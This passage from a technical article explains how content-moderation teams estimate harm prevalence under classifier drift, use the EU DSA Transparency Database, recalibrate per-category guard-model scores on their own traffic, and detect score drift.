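The error-rate correction gave 300 from the same labels. The methods disagree because each assumes a different rate stays fixed. The correction assumes the classifier still labels 80% of fraud as "fraud". The sum assumes 82.8% of the messages labelled "fraud" are still fraud, but the real figure in month 2 is 49%. The sum also can't change much. Even if the classifier labelled all 800 messages "illegal trade", the estimate would be 436.

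I built the example so that the correction's assumption holds, but the sum's assumption may be better on real traffic. Wu and Resnick (2024) explain how to think about this choice in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, which divides the estimation into two phases. In the calibration phase, researchers run a classifier on a base dataset, have people label a small sample, and fit a curve that gives the share of true cases at each score. The sample can include extra messages from rare score ranges, because the curve needs only the share at each score. The researchers then combine the curve with the scores of the whole dataset to estimate the joint distribution of scores and true labels.

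In the extrapolation phase, researchers run the same classifier on new data without labelling any of it, so they have to assume that some relationship between the classifier's output and the truth stays the same. If they assume a stable calibration curve, they use it to convert each new score to a probability and then average the probabilities. If they instead assume that true cases and other messages each keep the same spread of scores as before, they look for the mix of the two groups that best reproduces the new scores. Wu and Resnick call this a mixture model. The error-rate correction makes the same assumption about the classifier's labels instead of its scores.

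The mixture model's assumption suits cases where the category shapes the words. If half the fraudsters leave and the rest write as before, fraudulent messages become rarer but look the same. A stable calibration curve is more plausible when readers decide the category from the words, as they do with toxicity. Even then, the curve can shift, because different kinds of message can get the same score and one kind may become more common.

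A wrong assumption causes much larger errors when the classifier is weak. In one of Wu and Resnick's simulations, the true share rose from 20% to 60% and the mixture model's assumption was correct. Researchers who wrongly assumed a stable curve would have estimated the new share at 53% with a strong classifier but only 24% with a weak one. In another simulation, the true share was 33% and the curve was stable, but the mixture model with a weak classifier gave an estimate of 98%.

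### The false fall in toxicity in May 2022

Wu and Resnick tested the methods on comments about news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube. They scored the comments with Perspective, Jigsaw's service for rating the toxicity of text. For each story they took the same number of comments from each platform, so that a controversial story couldn't count for more on one platform than on another. Their 2022 data covered 15,564 stories, with about 4,300 to 5,600 comments per platform per day.

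The calibration data were comments from August 2021, about 1,150 from each platform. Five crowdworkers labelled each comment, and the majority decided whether it was toxic. Perspective's scores were too high on all three platforms. Fewer than half of the comments with a score of 0.5 were toxic, and the share was higher on YouTube than on the other two, so each platform needed its own calibration curve.

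In May 2022, Perspective began to return much lower scores for many comments. Averaging the raw scores would have shown toxicity dropping sharply on Reddit, YouTube and Twitter/X at the same time and staying down. Wu and Resnick fitted separate curves for the old and new versions of Perspective, using the same labelled comments. With these curves, estimated toxicity rose slightly on Reddit and YouTube after the change and fell slightly on Twitter/X. The apparent sharp drop was almost certainly an effect of the software, because a sudden, lasting improvement in people's manners on all three platforms is much less likely.

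The mixture model also produced a sharp fall in May, which is a reason to prefer the stable curve for this task. The two methods also ranked platforms differently. In late 2022, Twitter/X was more toxic than Reddit in the estimates that assumed a stable curve, but less toxic in those from the mixture model. Both methods had fairly narrow confidence intervals because they cover only sampling error, not the possibility that the method's assumption is wrong.

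Wu and Resnick's overall estimates were 12.9% for YouTube, 9.4% for Twitter/X and 7.8% for Reddit, but nobody labelled comments from 2022 to check them. A second labelled sample from that year would have shown which assumption held, as Wu and Resnick suggest. Repeating the analysis with another classifier is an easier check. If a method gives similar estimates with both classifiers, its assumption is more likely to be right.

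Perspective's change was large enough to notice, but an update that only moves some scams from "fraud" to "illegal trade" might go unnoticed. A company can detect such a shift by running the old and new versions on the same messages before it switches.

### Labelling a random sample every month

A company can avoid both assumptions by having people label a random sample of each month's messages. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the classifier's share for all messages and subtracts the classifier's average error in the sample:

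t = m − (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ).

Here n is the size of the sample, ŷᵢ is 1 if the classifier labelled message i "fraud", and yᵢ is 1 if the reviewers did. Suppose reviewers read 160 messages from month 2 and the sample matches the month's mix. They find 60 frauds, but the classifier labelled 98 of the messages "fraud". Its average error is 38/160, or 23.75 percentage points. Subtracting that from the 61.25% the classifier labelled "fraud" gives 37.5%, or 300 of the month's messages.

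Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when both use the same human labels. The difference is big in this example. The margins below are for a much larger platform with the same proportions as month 2, where reviewers label 160 random messages:

| Method | 95% margin around 37.5% |
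|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the sample | ±24 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±9 points |
| Human labels alone, ignoring the classifier | ±7.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±7 points |

The tuned version, PPI++, gives the classifier's labels less weight when they are poor. Here they are so poor that the basic method does worse than using the human labels alone, and PPI++ does only slightly better. If the classifier had labelled 95% of each category correctly, the basic method's margin would have been ±3.5 points. Category labels can therefore save a lot of reviewing only if they are accurate.

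The error-rate correction still has one advantage, because a company can reuse old rates in months when nobody labels anything. A sensible compromise is to label a sample every few months, use it to check whether the rates have changed, and correct the counts for the months in between.

Random samples also turn up few cases of a rare harm. Pinterest therefore makes posts with many views and high risk scores more likely to be sampled, then weights each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection. The risk scores affect only which posts it samples, so poor scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. But a language model does most of the labelling, so Pinterest still has to measure that model's errors against human labels.

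### The EU's database of moderation decisions

All these corrections require someone to read at least some of the messages. Outsiders can't do that with the largest public source of category totals, the DSA Transparency Database, which collects platforms' statements of reasons. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, point out that platforms write the records themselves and that nothing links a record to the post it concerns. Researchers therefore can't measure how often platforms chose the wrong category.

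Each record has exactly one main category, which the platform picks from a fixed list, according to the European Commission's *API and Schema*. Further categories and keywords, such as "phishing", are optional. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) analysed 156 million decisions by eight social media platforms from the database's first two months. Fewer than one in 100,000 had a second category, and 49% were in the same broad category, "scope of platform service".

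The category "scope of platform service" covered nudity, forbidden goods, age limits and language requirements, among other things. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, studied 353 million decisions from the database's first 100 days. They note that a platform could file a removed sexual image under pornography, under "scope of platform service" because of the nudity, or in some cases under the protection of minors. If two platforms used different categories, nobody could tell whether they had removed different content or just described it differently. Keywords might have helped, but YouTube's were all "other" because it hadn't finished matching its own rules to the list.

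On July 1, 2025, the Commission renamed the category "scope of platform service" to "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", dropped the category for pornography, and added categories for consumer information and cyber violence. A chart spanning that date would show removals of pornography falling to zero. Some of those removals probably moved to "other violation", whose keywords include adult sexual material, so that total could have jumped without any change in what people posted.

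Categories in the new list still overlap heavily. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, observe that anything a platform prohibits is also a violation of its terms. A platform that removes a scam can truthfully choose either "scams and/or fraud" or "other violation", and there is no rule for choosing between them. This argument from the list itself is convincing. They also had GPT-4.1 sort the written policies of 31 services into the categories. "Other violation" made up 21% of its labels, more than any other category. This result is weaker evidence, because the single person who checked a sample agreed with only 30% of the model's specific choices.

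Their paper also describes the database as dominated by catch-all reporting because over 99.8% of decisions cite a platform's terms rather than the law. But the database records the legal basis separately from the category. In Drolsbach and Pröllochs' data, 99.8% of decisions cited the terms, while 49% were in the broad category.

ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), a report from a US technology think tank, recommends replacing vague categories with specific ones and splitting "illegal or harmful speech" into two categories. Both changes would help, but platforms would still need a rule for choosing a category when several fit.

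Since the second half of 2025, large platforms' transparency reports have used the same categories as the database. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) describes it as now easy to compare the volume of decisions across platforms in areas such as scams and the protection of minors. The evidence so far doesn't support that. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the two sources for that half-year. For decisions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms, the totals should have matched:

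| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
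| X | none | 20.9 million |

The comparison can't show which source is right or why they differ. But if a platform's database records leave out most of its decisions, the split by category in those records may be unrepresentative too. The accuracy figures in the reports aren't enough to fill in the matrix A either, because the rules require them overall and by language but not by category.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. Much of that gap is a difference in reporting, because X files only decisions about illegal content and its own reports list millions of others.

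Broad categories make it hard to rank platforms by type of harm even when the records are complete. Suppose platform A files 10% of its decisions under fraud and 50% under "other violation", while platform B files 20% under fraud and 5% under "other violation". If all the specific labels are right, fraud accounts for anywhere from 10% to 60% of A's decisions and from 20% to 25% of B's, so either platform could have the higher share. A higher share wouldn't prove that users encounter more fraud there, since it could mean that the platform looks harder for it.

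Researchers can use the database for more modest comparisons. They can compare total volumes for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, whose two sources roughly agree, and look for contradictions between any platform's records and its reports. They can also follow one platform's categories over time, as long as the list of categories and how the platform uses it stay the same. If fraud decisions suddenly double, researchers have good reason to ask the platform why, but the cause could be more fraud, stricter enforcement or a new version of the classifier.

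## Recalibrating scores on deployment traffic

Recalibration adjusts a classifier's scores after training so that they match what reviewers find in a company's own traffic. Scores that were accurate on the developer's test set may not be accurate on that traffic. The company can correct its monthly fraud total without changing any message's score, but a moderator who sees "fraud, 0.8" needs that score to be right.

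Traffic can differ from a test set in three ways, which need different repairs:

| What differs | Example | What repairs the scores |
|---|---|---|
| How common harm is | Half of the test set is harmful, but only 1% of traffic | A formula, once the company knows the new rate |
| What the content looks like | Scammers adopt new wording | New labelled examples, and sometimes retraining |
| What the policy means | Counterfeit goods move from "fraud" to "illegal trade" | Labels under the new policy, and often retraining |

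### Correcting for how common harm is

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message x is harmful are

odds(harmful, given x) = odds(harmful) × P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless).

The first factor is the odds of harm before anyone reads the message. The fraction compares how often harmful and harmless messages look like x. If harm becomes rarer but each kind of message looks the same as before, only the first factor changes, so

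new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the share of harmful messages in the test set and π′ is the share in traffic.

Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, and 1% of traffic is harmful. The odds of harm fall from 1 to 1/99. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 1/99, or a probability of 1%. Other scores change like this:

| Score on the test set | Real probability if 1% of traffic is harmful | Real probability if 0.1% is harmful |
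|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 matters a lot here, so rounding logged scores to two decimals loses useful information. The formula also can't correct a score of exactly 1, which stays at 1 however rare harm is. This is a problem for guards that reason in writing, because nearly all their scores are 0 or 1.

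The correction also works when unsafe content becomes more common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a moderation classifier that becomes underconfident when adversarial content raises the unsafe rate to 35%, and applies the same correction to its log-odds.

To use the formula, a company needs π′, which it can estimate by labeling a random sample or by correcting a count of the classifier's labels, as in the fraud totals above. Methods such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) estimate the new rate of each class after deployment. The company then uses the ratio of new to old rates to update the scores.

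The formula's assumption often fails because developers tend to fill test sets with difficult harmless prompts, such as questions about killing a mosquito, whereas ordinary users mostly ask about recipes and spreadsheets. If those ordinary requests rarely get a high score, a score of 0.95 in traffic could correspond to a probability much higher than 16%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a jailbreak detector can look well calibrated on curated harmless prompts but have a very different false-positive rate on real users' messages.

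The correction is sometimes wrong in principle. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the example of weather forecasting, where today's conditions cause tomorrow's rain. A rainy month has more days with dark skies, but a given sky still means the same chance of rain. The same applies to toxicity, which readers judge from the words, so a surge of insults during an election is no reason to raise each insult's score.

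### Why each category needs its own correction

Test sets often contain similar numbers of examples of each harm, which is almost never true of traffic. Suppose fraud and illegal trade each make up 10% of a test set, but fraud is 1% of traffic and illegal trade is 0.1%. A message scores 0.6 for fraud and 0.8 for illegal trade, so its label is "illegal trade". Correcting for these rates multiplies the odds of fraud by 1/11 and the odds of illegal trade by 1/111. The scores become 0.12 for fraud and 0.035 for illegal trade, which makes fraud the much more likely category.

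Even this correction can be too simple, because it treats everything other than fraud as one class. Suppose a test set has 1,000 frauds, 1,000 cases of illegal trade and 1,000 harmless messages. The classifier gives a fraud score of 0.6 to 60 of the frauds, 30 of the illegal trade cases and 10 of the harmless messages, so the score is calibrated on this set. A million messages of traffic might include 10,000 frauds and 1,000 cases of illegal trade, with the rest harmless. If each kind of message gets this score at the same rate as in the test set, 600 frauds, 30 cases of illegal trade and 9,890 harmless messages will have it. The real chance that a message with this score is fraud is then 5.7%, but the formula gives 2.9%.

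The formula is wrong because half of the non-fraud messages in the test set were illegal trade, which the classifier easily mistakes for fraud, while nearly all non-fraud messages in traffic are harmless. The company can avoid the error by weighting each test item by its class's share of traffic divided by that class's share of the test set, and then recalculating the share of fraud at each score. If messages can break several rules, each combination of rules has to count as a separate class.

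Adjusting only the overall score doesn't change the category scores, so a message wrongly labelled "illegal trade" keeps that label. Applying the same increasing curve to all 14 category scores doesn't help either, because the highest score stays the highest. The labels can change only if different categories get different curves.

Separate curves still can't add information that the classifier lacks. In the earlier example of 1,000 flagged messages, those labelled "illegal trade" were more likely to be fraud than illegal trade, so accurate scores would change their label to "fraud". Correct labels would rise from 580 to 600. But every message would be labelled "fraud", and any log that keeps only the top label would show none of the 200 cases of illegal trade.

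### Fitting a curve for each category

If the content has changed as well as the rate of harm, the company needs labelled examples from its own traffic. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, for each category:

s′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b))),

where z is the log-odds of the original score. The slope a stretches or squeezes the scores, and the offset b moves them all up or down. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0, so it can't correct for rarer harm. The correction from a half-harmful test set to traffic with 1% harm is the case with a = 1 and b = ln(1/99), or about −4.6.

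Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular shape for the curve, only that a higher score never means a lower probability. For example, suppose reviewers label 100 messages at each of four fraud scores:

| Score | Frauds found | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 45 | 0.45 |

The share falls from 12% to 8% between the middle groups, so the method merges them and assigns both their average. The method can fit curves that Platt scaling can't, but it needs more labels and creates ties between messages that used to have different scores.

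Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) found in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* that Platt scaling and isotonic regression worked about equally well. They had language models rate texts for qualities such as politeness and hate speech, and output a confidence that each rating was close to the human one. They then fitted several calibration methods on 1,000 examples per quality. For GPT-5-mini, average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.533 to 0.031 with Platt scaling and 0.026 with isotonic regression, but only to 0.256 with temperature scaling.

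The recalibrated scores often bunched together near the average, which makes it hard to decide what to check first. The study therefore recommends temperature scaling, which keeps the scores more spread out, but in its own results temperature scaling was less accurate than Platt scaling. For GPT-5-mini, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between score and outcome (lower is better), was 0.249 with temperature scaling and 0.157 with Platt scaling. If a model's confidence barely predicts whether it is right, accurate scores will all be close to the average. A company that recalibrates a weak self-harm category may likewise find that hardly any message scores above 0.2. It should then get a better classifier, since spreading the scores out would only hide the problem.

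### Pooling related categories

A rare category may have too few labels to fit its own curve. The company can start with a curve fitted to several related categories and adjust it only as far as the rare category's labels justify.

Chen, Kur and colleagues used this method in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) for a detector that learns only from safe text and flags whatever looks unusual. The detector sorts texts into 50 to 200 clusters, and the same score means different things in different clusters. On one language model, a single threshold flagged no safe texts in 71 of the 98 clusters they examined, but more than half of the safe texts in seven others.

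They fitted a slope a and an offset b for each cluster by minimising

Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ(a, b) + λ[(a − a₀)² + (b − b₀)²],

where a₀ and b₀ come from all the clusters together, wᵢ is the weight of example i, and λ sets how strongly the pooled values pull. A cluster with many labels gets its own curve, while one with no labels keeps the pooled curve.

The adjustment used 1% of the unsafe and 1% of the harmless examples from two unfamiliar sources, along with a large amount of ordinary safe text. Across six language models, the simpler of the two detectors' AUROC rose from 0.27–0.75 to 0.96–0.99. Before the adjustment, it flagged 12–92% of the harmless texts from the unfamiliar sources; afterwards, it flagged at most 4%. With only about ten labelled examples of each kind, its AUROC was 0.73–0.89.

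These are large gains, but the clusters aren't harm categories, and the labelled examples came from the same sources as the test examples. Chen and colleagues measured ranking and error rates but not whether the new scores were accurate probabilities. The study is good evidence that a few labels can support many separate adjustments. It is unknown whether the same would work for fraud and self-harm.

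For harm categories, the calculation could be as simple as adding some pooled examples to each category's own. Suppose that half of the messages scoring about 0.8 for any kind of illegal sale belong in the category named. For weapons sales, reviewers have checked only ten such messages, and two were correct. If the company counts the pooled result as 30 examples, 15 of them correct, the new score is (2 + 15) / (10 + 30), or 0.43. Once reviewers have checked 300 weapons messages and found 60 correct, the score is (60 + 15) / (300 + 30), or 0.23. Pooling weapons sales with self-harm would make much less sense, because a classifier's errors on the two are mostly unrelated.

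A company that wants a guarantee for each category needs far more labels than it would to fit a reasonable curve. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labelled examples are needed to certify that at least 90% of an automated system's actions are right, with an 80% chance of success if the true figure is 95%. One group needs 179 examples. Fifty groups need 450 each, or 22,500 in total. If the true figure is only 91%, each of the fifty needs 13,407. Merging groups reduces the number of labels needed, but a certificate for "illegal sales" as a whole could hide a poor result for weapons.

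### What the labels cost

If a harm occurs once in 1,000 items, a company that wants 200 examples of it has to label about 200,000 random items. At 20 seconds each, that takes more than 1,100 hours. The same sample can serve every category, so the rarest category determines how large the sample must be.

It is much cheaper to label more of the items with high scores. Suppose the company has a million items, of which 1,000 contain the harm:

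| Score for this harm | Items | Harmful | Share labelled | Items labelled | Harmful items found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or above | 2,000 | 720 | 1 in 4 | 500 | 180 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 18,000 | 200 | 1 in 10 | 1,800 | 20 |
| Below 0.1 | 980,000 | 80 | 1 in 1,000 | 980 | usually none |

Reviewers find 200 examples by reading 3,280 items, which takes about 18 hours. But 6% of these items are harmful, compared with 0.1% of all traffic, so the company has to weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. An item from the top group counts as four items, and one from the bottom group counts as 1,000.

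Weights matter most when the same sample is used for several categories. If the company samples by fraud score, the share of fraud at each fraud score stays accurate even without weights. But many messages with a self-harm score of 0.3 will be in the sample only because they look like fraud, and these are probably less likely to be about self-harm than other messages with that score. Without weights, the self-harm curve would be too low.

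Large weights make the results unstable. In the table, the weighted total is usually 720 + 200 = 920, close to the true 1,000. But in about 1 in 13 samples, reviewers find a harmful item in the bottom group, and the weighted total jumps to 1,920 or more. Labelling more low-scoring items is the best protection.

Pinterest's measurement system shows that a large platform can sample this way every day. Dobi and colleagues give every post at least a small chance of selection and assign a typical score to new posts that don't have one yet, so posts the classifier missed can still be sampled. Labelling mostly with a language model cut costs by more than 90%, but a company that recalibrated with such labels would be fitting its scores to that model's output.

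### Why flagged and appealed items mislead

Moderation teams already have many labels from reviewing flagged posts and appeals, but these labels contain no information about items that score below the threshold. If scammers adopt wording that scores only 0.2 for fraud, no reviewer sees their messages, and judged by these labels, the classifier appears to work as well as before. A Platt curve fitted to flagged items will still give a probability for a score of 0.2, but that probability is a guess based on the shape of the curve.

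Appealed decisions are a biased sample for recalibration, because people appeal wrong decisions more often. Suppose a platform blocks 1,000 posts with a score of 0.8, and 800 are harmful, so the score is accurate. If half of the people with harmless posts appeal but only 5% of those with harmful posts do, the platform gets 100 appeals about harmless posts and 40 about harmful ones. Only 29% of the appealed posts are harmful. A company that recalibrated on appeals would lower the score from 0.8 to 0.29 and might stop blocking such posts. Weighting the appeals can't fix this, because nobody knows each person's chance of appealing.

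User reports also miss some harmful content because, as Dobi and colleagues point out, some people were looking for it and don't report it. At Pinterest, confirmed reports were only weakly related to how much harmful content people saw. Flags, appeals and reports are useful for finding new kinds of error, but a company should fit its curves to a sample it chose itself.

### Thresholds on new content and under new policies

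Pham and colleagues tested whether a threshold remains useful on unfamiliar content. Their guard decides a case only if its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model. They chose the threshold on development data so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases, and then applied it to three new benchmarks of agent records and custom policies:

| Benchmark | Cases decided, trained without a calibration penalty | Cases decided, trained with it |
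|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34% | 73% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 42% | 78% |
| DynaBench | 41% | 76% |

A team that expected to review at most 2,000 of every 10,000 cases would have received about 6,600 on ATBench without the penalty, and about 2,700 with it. The version without the penalty was more accurate on the cases it decided, with an F1 of 88% on ATBench compared with 75%, presumably because it kept only the easy ones. Its main failure was that it made the review workload unpredictable. Neither version used labels from the new benchmarks, so the experiment shows how poorly an old threshold can work on new content, but not how much recalibration on that content would have helped. In *Safety-Flag*, temperature scaling worked well when the fitting and test items came from the same pool. A company can meet that condition only by labelling its own traffic, as Ovalle and colleagues advise users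 of Iris Content Guard to do.

A policy change is harder to handle, even when the policy only becomes stricter or looser. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) had annotators grade 4,000 prompts and responses on five levels of severity. Everything above "benign" was unsafe under the strict policy, but only the top two levels were under the loose one. Even after they tuned each guard's threshold for each policy on a separate set of 400 labelled items, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 83% under the strict policy and 67% under the loose one.

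Much of that drop may come from the share of test items that count as unsafe, which is half under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one. F1 falls as that share shrinks. If a guard caught 83% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 17% of safe ones under both policies, its F1 would still fall from 83% to 71%.

FlexGuard, which Ding and colleagues trained to score severity from 0 to 100, fell only from 84% to 78%. This supports their main argument that severity scores adapt better than certainty scores. An ordinary guard model may assign a 99% probability that a mild insult breaks the rules, so raising its threshold doesn't reliably let mild insults through.

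Tuning thresholds on the small validation set, instead of fixing them at 20, 40 and 60, raised FlexGuard's average F1 from 80.3% to 81.8% on prompts and from 78.7% to 80.3% on responses. But Llama Guard 3 with a tuned threshold scored 66.67% under the strict policy, the same F1 as a guard that flags everything when half of the items are unsafe. Its threshold was probably so low that it blocked nearly every message. A company should check the false-positive rate before it adopts a threshold chosen for its F1.

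No threshold or calibration curve can correct for a change in what a category means. If phishing emails and counterfeit listings both score 0.9 for fraud, and the company moves counterfeits to "illegal trade", a new fraud curve can only lower both scores together. The classifier needs retraining, or a new prompt if its taxonomy is in the prompt.

As of December 2026, a search of research preprints found no study that recalibrates a guard model's harm categories on live traffic and then tests whether the new category scores are accurate. Companies may do this without publishing the results. Pinterest's system comes closest because it labels live traffic continuously, but it measures how common each violation is and does not adjust the classifier's scores. The case for recalibrating each category therefore rests on statistical reasoning and experiments with related tasks.

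### Detecting drift and deciding when to refit

A company can monitor its scores without labelling anything. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference set. The test statistic is

D = max over u of |F_recent(u) − F_reference(u)|,

where F(u) is the share of scores at or below u. An alarm sounds when D passes a limit set on traffic known to be stable. Over four classifiers and five kinds of change, the monitor correctly detected 86.8% of changes, and with a window of 100 it took about 40 messages on average.

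That was an easy test, because most of the changed streams replaced harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones. Real changes are usually much smaller. With two sets of 100 scores, D has to reach about 0.19 before chance is an unlikely explanation. If fraud rises from 1% to 2% of traffic, D changes by at most about 0.01, and each set would need roughly 37,000 scores to show it. Counting high fraud scores is more sensitive. If the classifier gives high scores to all fraudulent messages and no others, 5,000 messages would contain about 100 high scores instead of 50, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

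Mixed traffic also causes false alarms. Leong found 5.4 times as many on varied production traffic when the classifier's threshold came from a narrower sample. A company should set the threshold on its own traffic, including weekends and other periods when people write about different things.

An alarm shows that scores have changed, but not why. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats a change in how common defaults are as one possible cause of bad calibration, and tests whether that explanation fits the data. A moderation team can do the same by labelling a few hundred recent messages, sampled by score. If the odds correction makes the scores match the new labels, a change in frequency is enough to explain the mismatch. If it doesn't, the content or the policy has probably changed too.

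Score monitoring can't detect a policy change, because the same messages keep getting the same scores. The company knows when it rewrites a rule, but reviewers can also gradually change how they apply an old one. To check for this, the company can have reviewers relabel 200 old messages without seeing the original labels.

Updates to the language model are another reason to recheck a classifier's threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied small classifiers that read a language model's internal state. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC, a measure of ranking, changed by less than 0.006 in every case where the false-positive rate at least doubled or halved, so a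 team that checked only AUROC would have missed these changes.

Shire and Kim ran the stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold, which brought the false-positive rate back to about 1% in all nine cases where they report this test. This took little work and no new labels. But harmless prompts can't show how much harm the classifier now misses or whether it still names the right category, so a company should also keep a labelled set of harmful messages for each category and score it after every update.

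A company should refit a category's curve after any change to the model or the policy, and otherwise when labels show an error too large to be chance. If reviewers check 100 messages that scored about 0.8 for fraud and find that only 66 are fraud, the curve needs refitting, because the range from the audit example, 56% to 75%, excludes 80%. If they check 30 and find 21, the range is 52% to 83%. That includes 80%, so it is better to label more messages first, because refitting to every small fluctuation would add noise to the scores. The log should keep the original score, the recalibrated score and the version of the curve, so that an auditor can tell whether scores shifted because the traffic changed or because the curve was refitted.
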